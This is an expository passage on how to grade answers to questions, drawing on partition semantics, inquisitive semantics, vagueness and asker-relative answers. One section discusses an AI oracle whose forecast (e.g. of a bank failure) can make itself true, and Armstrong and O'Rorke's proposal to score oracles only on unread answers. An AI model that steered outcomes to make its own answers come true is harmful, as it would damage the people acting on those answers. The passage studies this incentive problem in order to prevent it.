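Another option is to add a third cell for borderline cases. This lets the grader accept "He's sort of tall", but it replaces one blurred boundary with two, because no sharp line separates borderline from tall or from not tall.

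Supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness that the philosopher Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, uses every reasonable cutoff. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose the reasonable cutoffs for "tall" are the nine whole numbers from 178 to 186 cm. If Ben is 190 cm tall, "yes" is true on all nine. If he is 181 cm tall, "yes" is true on four and false on five, so the grader should not mark it right or wrong. "Either he is tall or he isn't" remains true on every cutoff, as it should. But the range of reasonable cutoffs is itself vague, so the problem of where to draw the line recurs at each end of the range.

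Timothy Williamson and other epistemicists hold that "tall" has a sharp boundary but that nobody can know where it is. On this view the question still has a partition, but the grader can't tell which cell is true in borderline cases.

These theories lead to much the same advice for test writers. "Is Ben tall?" is worth keeping only if Ben's height puts the answer beyond dispute. Otherwise, it is better to ask "How tall is Ben?" and decide in advance how precise the answer must be.

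A similar gap appears in questions about groups. If someone asks "Did the partners sign?" and two of the three did, neither "yes" nor "no" seems right. Linguists call this homogeneity, and *Distinguishing Homogeneity from Vagueness* (2021) presents three tests that separate it from vagueness. A grader can repair this gap more easily than vagueness by adding a third cell for "some but not all", because that cell has sharp boundaries.

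### Mathematical questions

A mathematical truth holds in every possible world. Whether Ann signed varies from world to world, but 17 × 24 is 408 in all of them. The partition for "What is 17 × 24?" therefore has only one cell, which contains every world.

The five-step test can still catch a false reply. "418" is true in no world, so it leaves no cell open and fails. But every true reply leaves the one cell open and counts as complete. "408", "an even number", "2 + 2 = 4" and "Either it is raining or it isn't" all pass, and in this model they all express the same proposition. Partial answers are impossible, since there is no second cell to leave open.

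The question of whether Ann either signed or didn't also has one cell, and nobody needs to ask it. But mathematicians had good reason to ask whether the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is true. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

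The partition for "Is the Riemann hypothesis true?" had one cell in 1859 and still has one, despite what mathematicians have learned since. In Groenendijk and Stokhof's account, a person's information answers a question if all the worlds compatible with that information lie in one cell. By that definition, everyone has always had the answer, including people who have never heard of prime numbers. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience.

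One repair is to add impossible worlds. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* describes this approach, in which even tautologies can be false in some of the worlds a person considers possible. If the grader includes worlds where the Riemann hypothesis is false, the question of whether it is true has two cells, and "yes" rules one out. "2 + 2 = 4" rules out neither, as long as it is true in some worlds in each cell.

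It is difficult to decide which impossible worlds to include. If any set of sentences can describe a world, there is a world in which "Ann and Ben signed" is true and "Ann signed" is false. Simple inferences then fail, and the grader can no longer treat different wordings of a reply as equivalent. If instead every world must respect simple logical steps, the Riemann hypothesis is true in every world where the axioms are true, because a long proof is a chain of such steps. The second cell then disappears. A grader could limit the number of steps, but any particular limit would be arbitrary.

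Another repair uses truthmakers, the particular facts that make a statement true. Kit Fine and Stephen Yablo have developed such theories. On a wet day, rain makes "Either it is raining or it isn't" true, and rain has nothing to do with prime numbers. The grader can therefore reject that reply as irrelevant to the Riemann hypothesis, even though both statements are true in every world. Truthmakers are less helpful in choosing between "yes" and "no". To represent "no" as a real alternative, the grader has to say what would have made the hypothesis false, which again means describing something impossible.

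A third repair is to grade sentences instead of propositions. Shan and ten Cate show how to recognise answers by their logical form. Logic alone doesn't settle arithmetic, so if the grader treats mathematical terms as ordinary vocabulary, the Riemann hypothesis is neither a tautology nor equivalent to "2 + 2 = 4". But Shan and ten Cate also define what follows in a given context. If that context includes the axioms the proof relies on, the hypothesis follows from it and the question is trivial again.

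Graders can avoid the problem by specifying the form of the answer. For "What is 17 × 24?", the key should require a numeral, which excludes the true but useless answer "24 × 17". For a yes/no question about a theorem, a bare "yes" shows little because a guess has a good chance of being right, so it is better to ask for a proof and check it. A proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects each step without reference to possible worlds. The grader must still confirm that the formal statement matches the question, since the checker will also accept a proof of something else.

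### "Why" and "how" questions

Asked why Ann signed the contract, people might say that the price was good, that her brother asked her to, or that she was tired of negotiating. These answers are not cells, because all three could be true. The grader could make eight cells from their combinations, as with the three signers. But unlike the question about the signers, which named its candidates, "Why did Ann sign?" doesn't name any reasons, so someone could always add another or describe one in more detail.

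The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that a "why" question is incomplete until the context supplies a set of alternatives to contrast with the fact and a standard for what counts as a relevant reason, such as a cause, a motive or a justification. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Art is a vegan and is allergic to chocolate. If someone asks why he ate fruit for dessert instead of ice cream, the answer is that he is a vegan, but if they ask why he ate fruit instead of chocolate, the answer is his allergy. A grader whose key lists only one of these answers will mark some correct replies wrong.

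The standard of relevance is harder to define. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen put so few limits on it that almost anything could count as an answer to almost any "why" question. The theory therefore identifies what a grader's answer key has to specify but doesn't help the grader write it.

Partition theorists have mostly left "why" questions out because it is hard to say what a full answer would be. Shaheen (2010), in *Relevance-Based Partition Semantics for Why-Questions*, argues that context can determine one. Suppose someone explains John McCain's defeat in the 2008 US presidential election by his choice of running mate, and someone else objects that this is only part of the explanation, citing Hurricane Katrina, the economy and the war in Iraq. The objection seems to make sense only if a complete answer is possible. Others have pointed out that one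 can always ask "But why?" again, but Shaheen replies that this is a new question.

That reply seems right, but it doesn't give the grader a list of cells. People can recognise an answer as incomplete without agreeing on what would complete it, and political scientists could keep adding reasons for McCain's defeat. Shaheen's physics example is more promising, because "why" questions are gradable when the context leaves just one thing open. A class has learned the formula for how far a ball travels, and the teacher asks why a ball launched at 35 degrees went 154 metres. Everything but the launch speed is already known, so there is one cell for each speed, and the true cell is the one for about 40 metres per second.

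A question can have a false presupposition. "Why did Cal sign?" presupposes that Cal signed, so the answer key needs a cell for "he didn't". In other cases the fact is real but has no explanation of the kind requested. In van Fraassen's example, ten people have untreated syphilis and only John develops paresis, a complication that strikes some patients at random. There may be nothing that explains why John got it and the other nine didn't, so the key needs a cell for "there is no such reason".

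"How" questions add another ambiguity. "How did Ann sign?" might be about her manner (reluctantly), her means (with a fountain pen) or her method (through a lawyer). Jaworski develops a separate logic for each of these and for questions about mechanisms, and notes that philosophers had written comparatively little about "how" questions. Even when it is clear which kind of "how" is meant, it may not be clear how detailed the answer should be. Some "how" questions, such as how to get from London to Oxford, also have several acceptable answers.

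A grader can often replace the question with one that has a fixed list of possible answers. "Which of these three reasons did Ann give in her letter?" has eight cells, and anyone with the letter can find the true one. This question is narrower because the reasons Ann gave may not be the ones that moved her. If the test is about explanation itself, the grader needs a list of points that a good explanation must cover, and should report the result as a judgement of quality, not as a count of cells.

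### Questions whose answer changes the facts

The question "Will you answer no to this question?" divides possible worlds into two well-defined cells, those in which the system answers "no" and those in which it doesn't. But the system's reply determines which cell is the true one, and both "yes" and "no" are false. If the system says "no", it has answered "no", so the correct answer was "yes". If it says "yes", it hasn't answered "no", so the correct answer was "no".

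The table compares this with three other questions. In the last one, depositors believe whatever the forecaster says and withdraw their money if they expect the bank to fail.

| Question | True answer if the reply is "yes" | True answer if the reply is "no" | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Did Ann sign?" | yes | yes | "yes" |
| "Will you answer no to this question?" | no | yes | neither |
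| "Will you answer yes to this question?" | yes | no | both |
| "Will the bank fail this week?" | yes | no | both |

A reply is correct if it matches the answer that is true once the reply has been given. The true answer to an ordinary question doesn't depend on the reply, so exactly one reply matches. A grader can detect a question with no fixed true cell by filling in a row of this table and checking whether the second and third columns differ.

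The exact wording of a reply to "Will you answer no to this question?" can matter. If "answer no" means using the word "no", the system can truthfully reply "I won't." If it covers any reply with the same meaning, that reply is false. Someone else can answer the question about the system, because their reply doesn't affect what the system says. The grader can put the question about the first system to a different system or drop it.

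The bank question is more troubling because it looks ordinary. A grader who waits a week and checks the outcome will give full marks to either forecast, even though one of them ruined the bank. Training the system on these scores would not favor the harmless answer.

Asking for a probability helps only partly. Suppose announcing a probability p makes the actual chance of failure 0.1 + 0.6p. A forecast of 25% is then accurate, because 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25. At least one accurate forecast exists if the actual chance varies continuously with the announced one. But there may be several, and accuracy alone is no reason to choose the least harmful one.

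Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed scoring the system only when nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke describe the idea in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), where an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. After the oracle answers, a random process occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and a program later scores the hidden answer against what happened. If people do read the answer, the oracle gets a fixed score whatever it said. It can therefore improve its score only by being right about what happens when nobody reads the answer.

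This limits the cells to worlds in which nobody reads the answer. If the bank would survive the week without a forecast, "no" is the only correct answer to whether it will fail, and a system can't earn marks by answering "yes" and starting a panic that makes the bank fail.

The method is slow. If the process hides one answer in a hundred, the grader gets an average of one score per hundred questions. The method also requires an outcome that a program can check without revealing the answer. Finally, an answer that would be right if no one read it may be wrong once people read it and act on it. Suppose the oracle is asked which of two roads will be emptier at five o'clock. The coast road may be the correct answer if no one sees it, but if every driver reads it and takes the coast road, that road will be jammed.

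Armstrong's method works only when the answer changes the facts by influencing its readers. It doesn't help with "Will you answer no to this question?", because a system that answers "no" has done so whether or not anyone reads it.

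## List answers and questions with several acceptable answers

People usually answer "Who signed?" with a list of names, and a list has two readings. Taken literally, "Ann and Ben signed" leaves two cells open, because it is true whether or not Cal signed. But most listeners would conclude that Cal did not sign. Linguists call this the exhaustive reading, and it leaves only one cell open.

The choice of reading can raise a mark or lower it. In the table, Ann and Ben signed and Cal did not, as before.

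| Reply | Read literally | Read exhaustively |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann and Ben" | 2 open; true, partial | 1 open; true, complete |
| "Ann" | 4 open; true, partial | 1 open; false, complete |
| "Ann, Ben and Cal" | 1 open; false, complete | 1 open; false, complete |
| "Ann and Ben, but I'm not sure about Cal" | 2 open; true, partial | 2 open; true, partial |

The exhaustive reading raises the score of "Ann and Ben" but lowers the score of "Ann", which changes from an incomplete truth into the false claim that only Ann signed. It doesn't affect the last reply, because the speaker has cancelled the exhaustive reading. Phrases such as "among others", "including" and "at least" also cancel it. A grader who has asked for a full list can reasonably read a list as exhaustive, but should check for such phrases first.

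### What it takes to know who signed

Linguists have mostly studied completeness through sentences about knowledge, such as "The clerk knows who signed." *The pragmatics of exhaustivity in embedded questions* (Fricke, Destruel and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard names for the three readings of this sentence discussed earlier. The weakly exhaustive reading, which is Karttunen's test, requires the clerk to know of everyone who signed that they signed. The intermediate reading also requires the clerk not to believe falsely that anyone else signed. The strongly exhaustive reading, which the partition theory predicts, requires the clerk to know that nobody else signed. The stronger readings entail the weaker ones.

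The linguist Irene Heim accepted the strong reading for "know" but argued in 1994 that other verbs, such as "surprise", need a different one. Suppose the clerk expected nobody to sign. The clerk is then surprised by who signed, but not by who didn't. "Who signed?" and "Who didn't sign?" have the same partition, so the partition can't explain the difference. Heim concluded that a question's basic meaning is a set of answers that may overlap, as in Hamblin's 1973 account.

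The intermediate reading entered the debate later. Fricke and colleagues repeat an example by Nathan Klinedinst and Daniel Rothschild in which only Frank and Emilio sang on a television show. In a phone survey, Arthur is sure that those two sang and unsure about everyone else, while Bert names Frank, Emilio, Bill and Ted. The organisers send a prize only to Arthur, on the grounds that he told them who sang and Bert didn't. Both named every singer, so the weak reading doesn't distinguish them. Both fail on the strong reading, since even Arthur never ruled anyone out.

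Fricke and colleagues used bets about an invented reality show with five contestants to find out which readings people would act on. Each betting slip was a bet that a presenter knew something, such as which contestants wore contact lenses. The front showed what the presenter had said, and the back showed the facts. Half the participants decided whether to pay 10 cents to redeem a slip, which returned 30 cents if the bet was won. The others played the betting office and lost money if they wrongly refused to pay out. The German speakers played for cash and the American students for course credit.

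| What the presenter said | English speakers who accepted "knows" | German speakers who accepted "knows" |
|---|---|---|
| Named the right people and ruled out the rest | 25 of 25 | 24 of 24 |
| Named the right people and was unsure about the rest | 12 of 25 | 11 of 24 |
| Named the right people and some wrong ones | 3 of 25 | 1 of 24 |

Cremers and Chemla's experiments had found about 90% acceptance in the middle case. Fricke and colleagues suggest that people are more generous when nothing is at stake, and accept sentences that they wouldn't use themselves. There were too few participants for the exact percentages to mean much, but the pattern is the same in both languages and shows where graders are likely to disagree. Almost everyone rejects a list with wrong names, but people disagree about a correct list from someone who doesn't know whether it is complete. A marking scheme should specify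 in advance how to score the second kind of list.

### How exhaustive readings produce the cells

If Heim is right that questions mean sets of overlapping answers, the partition's cells must have another source. Fox proposes that they come from the exhaustive reading.

The basic answers to "Who signed?" have to include groups, because three single names can't identify eight cells. With Ann, Ben and Cal there are seven such answers: three with one name, three with two, and one with all three. Let Q be the set of basic answers and p one of them. In the simplest version, reading p exhaustively means keeping only those worlds in p where every true basic answer follows from p:

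Exh(Q, p) = {w in p : for every q in Q, if w is in q, then p ⊆ q}

If p is "Ann and Ben signed", a world where all three signed is excluded, because "Cal signed" is true there but doesn't follow from p. The remaining worlds are those where only Ann and Ben signed, which make up exactly one cell. The other six answers give six more cells in the same way. The seven cells don't overlap, and together they cover every world where somebody signed. The cell for "nobody" is missing, which fits Dayal's view that such questions presuppose at least one signer.

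Fox turns this into a condition on questions. Reading the basic answers exhaustively must produce a partition of the worlds that the speakers consider possible. Every cell must come from some basic answer, and every basic answer must produce a cell.

Some of the evidence comes from questions that sound wrong, such as "Tell me how fast you didn't drive." If the driver was doing exactly 60, "less than 61" is true, but "less than 60.5" is also true and more informative. There is always a number closer to 60 that gives a more informative true answer, so there is no strongest true answer to read exhaustively. "Tell me how fast you drove" sounds fine and doesn't have this problem, because "at least 60" is its strongest true answer.

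Fox's proposal gives a grader a reason to award full marks to a bare list. "Ann and Ben" is not itself a cell, but it identifies one if the listener assumes the speaker left nobody out.

### When one example is enough

Suppose a traveller asks, "Where can I buy a newspaper?" The station and the kiosk sell newspapers, and the supermarket doesn't. The partition theory gives this question eight cells, one for each combination of sellers, so a complete answer must cover all three places. But "At the station" is a good reply, since the traveller only wants one paper. Linguists call this kind of question a mention-some question.

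The grader can't replace the eight cells with three, one for each place, because "at the station" and "at the kiosk" are both true here, and two cells can't share a world. Moving the worlds with both sellers into the station's cell would remove the overlap, but choosing the station over the kiosk would be arbitrary.

Ciardelli (2017), in *Question Meaning = Resolution Conditions*, proves that no other choice of cells would work. If a question has a partition, then each world has one complete answer, a true proposition A, and a true proposition settles the question exactly when it entails A. Suppose the station and the kiosk both sell newspapers. "The station sells newspapers" and "The kiosk sells newspapers" each settle the traveller's question, so both must entail A. But then "The station or the kiosk sells newspapers" also entails A and should settle the question. It doesn't, because the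 traveller still wouldn't know which way to walk. No such A exists, so the question has no partition.

Belnap called the assumption of one complete answer the "unique-answer fallacy". Ciardelli gives two more kinds of question that violate it. One allows a margin of error, as in Yablo's example "How many stars are there in the Milky Way, give or take ten?" If the true number is n, both n and n + 1 are acceptable. Any answer key with a tolerance has this structure. The other kind accepts an answer to either of two questions, as in "What is Alice's phone number, or what is her email address?"

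A question's wording often doesn't show whether one answer is enough or a complete list is needed. Moyer and Syrett (2018), in *Contextual, Lexical and Structural Factors Licensing Mention-Some Embedded Questions*, discuss "Mary knows where to find coffee", which could mean that Mary knows one place or all of them. Dekker, Aloni and Butler (2006), in *Questions in Dynamic Semantics*, note that people who ask where to buy an Italian newspaper usually, but not always, want to hear of one place.

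Fox tries to explain mention-some questions without giving up the partition, using a familiar effect of "or". "You are allowed to have cake or ice cream" normally means that you may choose either. Similarly, "You can buy a newspaper at the station or the kiosk" can mean that both places sell newspapers. If the sentence is read exhaustively, it also implies that the supermarket doesn't sell them, so it identifies the true cell. Fox then counts any true basic answer that entails this "or" statement as good enough. "At the station" entails it, so the traveller has an answer.

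This account has two problems. First, as initially stated, it would also accept the literal "or" statement from someone who doesn't know which of the two places sells newspapers. Fox suggests several fixes, such as accepting only the strongest answers in the set. Second, the account depends on a word like "can", which some mention-some questions lack. For example, someone who needs a lift might ask, "Who is going to the party by car?" Fox suggests that this question requests a full list, limited to the people whose plans the hearer knows. But then a hearer who knows of four drivers and names one would have answered incompletely, which seems wrong.

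### Inquisitive semantics

The main rival to the partition theory is inquisitive semantics, which Ivano Ciardelli, Jeroen Groenendijk and Floris Roelofsen developed from about 2009. It defines a question by what would settle it, and allows for more than one way to settle it.

An information state is the set of worlds compatible with some body of information. A state resolves a question if anyone with that information would have an answer. The meaning of a question Q is the set of all states that resolve it, written Res(Q). If a state resolves a question, every subset of it does too, because ruling out more worlds only adds information, and extra information can't take away an answer.

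For "Who signed?", understood as a request for the full list, the definition gives back the partition:

Res(who signed) = {s : s ⊆ c for some cell c}

For the newspaper, let S, K and M be the sets of worlds in which the station, the kiosk and the supermarket sell newspapers. Then

Res(where to buy one) = {s : s ⊆ S or s ⊆ K or s ⊆ M}

S and K overlap in the worlds where both places sell newspapers, which the theory allows. The next table compares the two demands on the same question.

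| What the reply establishes | Resolves "List every place"? | Resolves "Name one place"? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the station and the kiosk sell them | yes | yes |
| The station sells them | no | yes |
| The kiosk sells them | no | yes |
| The station or the kiosk sells them, but not which | no | no |
| Only the supermarket sells them | yes | yes |

The reply in the last row resolves both questions even though it is false, just as a false reply can be complete in the partition theory. For a mention-some question, the grader must therefore check that at least one place the reply gives as an answer is correct.

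A relation between worlds was enough for the partition, but questions with several acceptable answers need sets of states. Ciardelli shows that relating two worlds whenever they share an acceptable answer fails, using an example about the colours Alice likes that works equally well with shops. Suppose the traveller knows that exactly two of the three places sell newspapers. The sellers could be the station and the kiosk, the kiosk and the supermarket, or the station and the supermarket. Any two of these possibilities have a seller in common, so all three are related to one another, and the question counts as settled under this relation. But no single place sells newspapers in all three possibilities, so the traveller still doesn't know where to go. The earlier attempt to drop transitivity failed for the same reason.

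### Conditional questions

Suppose someone asks, "If Ann signs, will Ben sign too?" The expected answers are "If Ann signs, Ben will" and "If Ann signs, Ben won't". In the simplest logical treatment, a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Both answers are true if Ann doesn't sign, so they overlap and can't be cells of a partition.

A partition can separate the worlds in which both sign, those in which Ann signs without Ben, and those in which Ann doesn't sign. But "If Ann signs, Ben will" rules out only the second of these cells, so it counts as a partial answer under the five-step test, even though it is exactly what the asker wanted. To get full marks, the system would have to predict whether Ann will sign, which wasn't part of the question.

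In inquisitive semantics, a state resolves the question if it lies wholly inside either of the two conditional answers, so either one is enough. "Ann won't sign" also resolves it, because it lies inside both. Since the two answers normally compete, a grader can recognise that a reply entailing both dispels the question, which a plain partition can't show.

A conditional reply can also be the best answer to a question without an "if". Dekker, Aloni and Butler imagine someone who asks who is coming to a party in order to decide whether to go. Nobody can give the full guest list, because it depends on the asker's own decision. A useful reply is "If you go, these people will be there." Dekker, Aloni and Butler stay close to the partition theory by using what they call a pseudo-partition, which divides the worlds in which the asker goes but doesn't separate any of them from the worlds in which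 the asker stays home. This works for conditional questions, but Ciardelli's three-world example shows that a relation between worlds can't handle mention-some questions.

### What inquisitive semantics adds and loses

Ciardelli argues that inquisitive semantics keeps the strengths of the partition theory and covers more questions. Where a partition exists, the partition and the set of states that resolve the question can each be recovered from the other. A state resolves the question if all its worlds are equivalent, and two worlds w and v are equivalent if the state {w, v} resolves the question. A grader who switches theories therefore doesn't have to re-mark answers to ordinary "who" questions.

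The theory also keeps the definitions for combining questions simple. To resolve "What is Alice's phone number, and what is her email address?", a state must resolve both parts, so the set of states that resolve the combined question is the intersection of the sets for its two parts. With "or" in place of "and", resolving either part is enough, so the set is the union. The partition theory handles "and" in the same way but has no general treatment of "or", because the union of two equivalence relations isn't always an equivalence relation.

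According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a question has a partition exactly when the union of any resolving states that have a world in common also resolves it. To test this, a grader can take two acceptable answers that could both be true and join them with "or". The traveller's question has no partition because "the station or the kiosk" is not an acceptable answer to it. The Milky Way question also fails the test, because being told that one of two overlapping ranges is correct doesn't give the asker either range.

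The main drawback of using Res(Q) is that it has no single true cell, so the grader can't measure progress by counting open cells. "The station or the kiosk, I forget which" is more helpful than silence, but Res(Q) only shows that neither the reply nor silence resolves the question. One solution is to keep both the partition and Res(Q). The eight cells show how much a reply rules out, and the resolving states show whether the traveller has heard enough.

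Inquisitive semantics doesn't test whether an answer is relevant either. "Alice loves risotto, and her phone number is 06389203" resolves the question of Alice's phone number. Ciardelli accepts this because resolving a question is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reply to be appropriate in conversation. The basic theory also doesn't determine whether a particular "where" question calls for one place or all of them. *Wh-questions in dynamic inquisitive semantics* (Roelofsen and Dotlacil, 2023) develops a version that derives both readings, but the grader still has to choose between them.

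### Choosing between "all", "only these" and "at least one"

For a question about which items belong on a list, let T be the set of correct items and N the set of items that the reply names. A grader can make three demands:

- **All:** every correct item is on the list (T ⊆ N).
- **Only these:** every item on the list is correct (N ⊆ T).
- **At least one:** the list contains a correct item (N ∩ T ≠ ∅).

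With Ann and Ben as the correct items, five replies fare as follows.

| People named | All | Only these | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben | pass | pass | pass |
| Ann | fail | pass | pass |
| Ann, Ben, Cal | pass | fail | pass |
| Ann, Cal | fail | fail | pass |
| nobody ("I don't know") | fail | pass | fail |

The grader can choose between "all" and "at least one" by deleting one item from a correct list and considering whether the asker would still have an answer. The list of signers is wrong or incomplete without Ben, so that question needs "all". The traveller can still buy a newspaper if the kiosk is left out, so "at least one" is enough. Belnap's question "What are two of your friends called?" needs at least two.

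The grader should normally add "only these" to whichever of the other two it chooses. Without it, a system can pass every time by naming every candidate. This matters even when one example is enough. The philosopher B. R. George imagines two people who both know that the shop Newstopia sells Italian newspapers, but one also wrongly believes that PaperWorld, a stationery shop, sells them. George argues that although both people know the same true answers, they can differ in whether they know where to buy an Italian newspaper. A traveller who hears both names might walk to the wrong shop.

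Current grading prompts include similar rules. A prompt in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) instructs a model to give no marks if a reply includes a wrong answer as well as the correct one, or offers several alternatives without committing to the right one. The model is also told to ignore inaccurate details that don't answer the question. These rules suit a question with one correct answer, but anyone using them on the newspaper question would have to specify that "the station or the kiosk, both sell them" is a list of correct answers and not a failure to commit.

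Requiring "all" where one example is enough marks "At the station" as incomplete and rewards systems that pad their replies with more shops. Requiring only "at least one" where the asker needs them all is usually more dangerous. If someone with a nut allergy asks which dishes contain nuts, a reply that names one of the three passes, but it could put them in hospital. *FIRE* (2026), a paper on making AI agents more reliable, includes a check for this mistake. When a task explicitly asks for every valid answer on its own line, the check reminds the agent to list all the candidates and test each one before it finishes.

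A test's format can also demand the wrong number of answers. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a set of multiple-choice questions that each have several correct options, points out that existing prompts often ask for "the single, most likely answer choice". A model that follows this instruction will fail any question that requires all the correct options, however much it knows.

Splitting a reply into items makes the three demands easy to apply, but only if the answer key is right. A prompt in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) shows a model how to do this. One of its examples splits "The Atlantic and Pacific Oceans", a reply to the question of which oceans border the USA, into two items. Both are correct, so the reply passes "only these" and "at least one". It fails "all", because Alaska also has a coast on the Arctic Ocean. A grader who used the two extracted items as the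 key would penalise a system for giving the full answer.

A reply can only pass or fail these demands, so credit for an almost complete list needs a separate measure. The demands also apply only to the names listed, so they can't show whether the system believes its list is complete. Arthur's hedged list of singers, for example, passes both "all" and "only these". If the strong reading matters, as it would for a list of allergens, the evaluator should ask for it directly: "List every dish that contains nuts, and state whether any others might."

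## What the asker already believes and needs

Which cells a reply leaves open depends on what the asker already knows. For an asker who knows nothing about who signed, "Ben signed" leaves open four of the eight cells of "Who signed?", so it counts as a partial answer. But it fully answers the question for an asker who already knows that Ann signed and Cal didn't, because only one cell remains.

Groenendijk and Stokhof built their account of answers around such cases. In *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, they start from the idea that a question signals a gap in the asker's information and that an answer is meant to fill it. Whether a statement is an answer therefore depends on who is asking as well as on the question. They call an answer in this sense a "pragmatic answer" and use "semantic answer" for the cells of the partition.

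### Scoring against an information set

An asker's information set J contains the worlds compatible with what the asker believes. The more the asker believes, the fewer worlds it contains. To test a reply P against J, a grader takes three steps:

1. Restrict the question to J, as for false presuppositions, so that only the cells that share a world with J are left.
2. Add the reply by keeping only the worlds in J where P is true. If there are none, leave J as it was.
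3. Count the cells that remain.

"Complete", "partial" and "no answer" mean the same as in the five-step test, except that only the cells that the asker's beliefs leave open count. The table applies the steps to "Ben signed", which is true.

| What the asker believes | Cells before | Cells after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 8 | 4 | partial |
| Ann signed and Cal didn't | 2 | 1 | complete |
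| Ben signed | 4 | 4 | no answer |
| Neither Ann nor Ben signed (false) | 2 | 2 | no answer |

The same true reply gets anything from full marks to none. The score seems fair in the third row, where the asker learns nothing new, but wrong in the last row, where the reply corrects a false belief. Groenendijk and Stokhof's procedure can add information but can't remove a belief.

A grader can avoid this problem by using only what the asker knows. Groenendijk and Stokhof distinguish a person's belief set from their knowledge set. Nobody can know something false, so the knowledge set always contains the actual world. Every true reply contains it too, so a true reply can never conflict with what the asker knows. The asker in the last row knows nothing relevant, so "Ben signed" reduces their eight cells to four, as in the first row.

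Information sets also leave out how sure the asker is. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* (Warstadt, Agha and Franke, 2026) gives the example of Jones, who has seen three apples drawn from a barrel, two red and one green, and has estimated the chance that the next will be red. Someone who has counted all the apples then confirms his estimate. The confirmation rules out neither "red" nor "green" and doesn't change the estimate, but Jones can now rely on it.

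Warstadt and colleagues asked people how likely a "yes" was before and after they read a reply, and how committed they were to each estimate. The Bayes factor best predicted how relevant people found a reply. It compares how likely the reply would be if the answer were "yes" with how likely it would be if the answer were "no". It predicted these judgments better than entropy reduction and Kullback–Leibler divergence, the two measures from Warstadt and Agha's earlier experiment. Also accounting for how committed people were improved the predictions further.

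### True replies that mislead

False beliefs are a poor basis for scoring, but a grader needs to know them to predict what the asker will conclude from a reply. Suppose Dora wants to know whether Ann signed. She believes that Ann always signs if Ben does, and someone tells her, "Ben signed." By itself, this reply rules out neither "yes" nor "no". But Dora's information set contains no worlds in which Ben signed without Ann, so the reply leaves only worlds in which both signed, and she concludes that Ann signed.

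Groenendijk and Stokhof work through the four ways the facts could turn out in such a case:

| Who really signed | The reply "Ben signed" | Dora's conclusion that Ann signed |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | true | true |
| Ben but not Ann | true | false |
| Ann but not Ben | false | true |
| Neither | false | false |

Dora gets a false answer from a true statement in the second row, and in the third she gets a true answer from a false statement, but only by luck. Groenendijk and Stokhof point out that a false statement can never let someone *know* the answer. Even in the first row, Dora doesn't know that Ann signed unless she knew, and didn't just believe, that Ann signs whenever Ben does.

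A grader who checks only the reply will pass the second row, and one who checks only what Dora ends up believing will pass the third. It is better to record both results, which makes "true but misleading" a separate category and lets the grader decide how much of the blame belongs to the system.

That depends on whether the system could have foreseen the mistake. If Dora never mentioned her belief about Ann, the system had no way to correct it. If she wrote "Ann always signs when Ben does, so did she sign?", a good reply would be "No. Ben signed, but Ann didn't."

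Other misleading replies rely on assumptions that almost everyone makes. Potts borrows an example from Solan and Tiersma in which someone who has lost a wallet asks a companion where it is. The companion, who has secretly taken it, replies, "I saw it on the kitchen table earlier." This may well be true, but the owner will hear it as "No, but it was on the table earlier", on the assumption that a helpful person who knew more would have said so. A grader can include this assumption in any asker's information set and mark the reply as misleading without knowing anything about that asker. Whether the companion meant to deceive is a separate question that depends on the companion's own beliefs.

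### Indirect answers

Now suppose Dora has no views about Ann's habits. She asks whether Ann signed, and someone replies, "If Ben signed, so did Ann." Like the earlier conditional replies, this leaves both cells open but gives her something to find out next. She can ask about Ben, and if he signed, she has her answer. This helps because she may find someone who saw Ben sign but knows nothing about Ann.

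Groenendijk and Stokhof call this an indirect answer and try to define it using dependence between questions. One question depends on another if at least one answer to the second would rule out an answer to the first. A reply is an indirect answer if it makes the original question depend more on some other question, so that more answers to the other question would help. Before the reply, Dora would have learned nothing about Ann from either "Ben signed" or "Ben didn't sign", but afterwards she would learn something from "Ben signed".

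As it stands, this definition counts almost any reply as an indirect answer. Suppose the reply is "It rained that day", which has nothing to do with the contract. Consider the artificial question "Is it true that if it rained, Ann signed?", where the conditional is false only if it rained and she didn't sign. Before Dora hears about the rain, "no" would tell her that Ann didn't sign, but "yes" would leave open whether she did. Once Dora knows that it rained, either answer would tell her whether Ann signed. Her question now depends more on the artificial one, so the definition counts the remark about rain as an indirect answer.

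Groenendijk and Stokhof exclude such cases by adding that the two questions must not be "conversationally equivalent". Two questions are equivalent in this sense if the asker expects exactly the same people to be able to answer both. Dora knows it rained, and rain has no bearing on whether Ann signs, so Dora can expect an answer to the artificial question only from someone who knows whether Ann signed. The artificial question therefore gives her no new person to ask, whereas the question about Ben does.

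They could state this condition only informally, because it concerns what the asker believes about other people's knowledge, which their simple information sets don't represent. They therefore left indirect answers out of their definition of relevance, while admitting that this was a mistake. Agha and Warstadt's broader test, which also takes into account the negation of a reply, accepts "If Ben signed, so did Ann", but it doesn't check whether the asker can find out about Ben.

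A grader can make that check by hand. "If the contract has a notary's stamp, all three signed" is useful to someone holding the contract and much less useful to someone who has no access to it. Graders could reasonably give conditional replies like this their own label and award credit only if the asker could realistically find out whether the condition holds.

### Answers by description

People often identify someone by a description instead of a name. Suppose Ann and Ben are the two parties to a lease, and only one of them has signed it so far. Someone asks who, and the reply is "The tenant signed." If the asker doesn't know which of them is the tenant, there are four possibilities:

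| | Ann signed | Ben signed |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann is the tenant** | the tenant signed | the landlord signed |
| **Ben is the tenant** | the landlord signed | the tenant signed |

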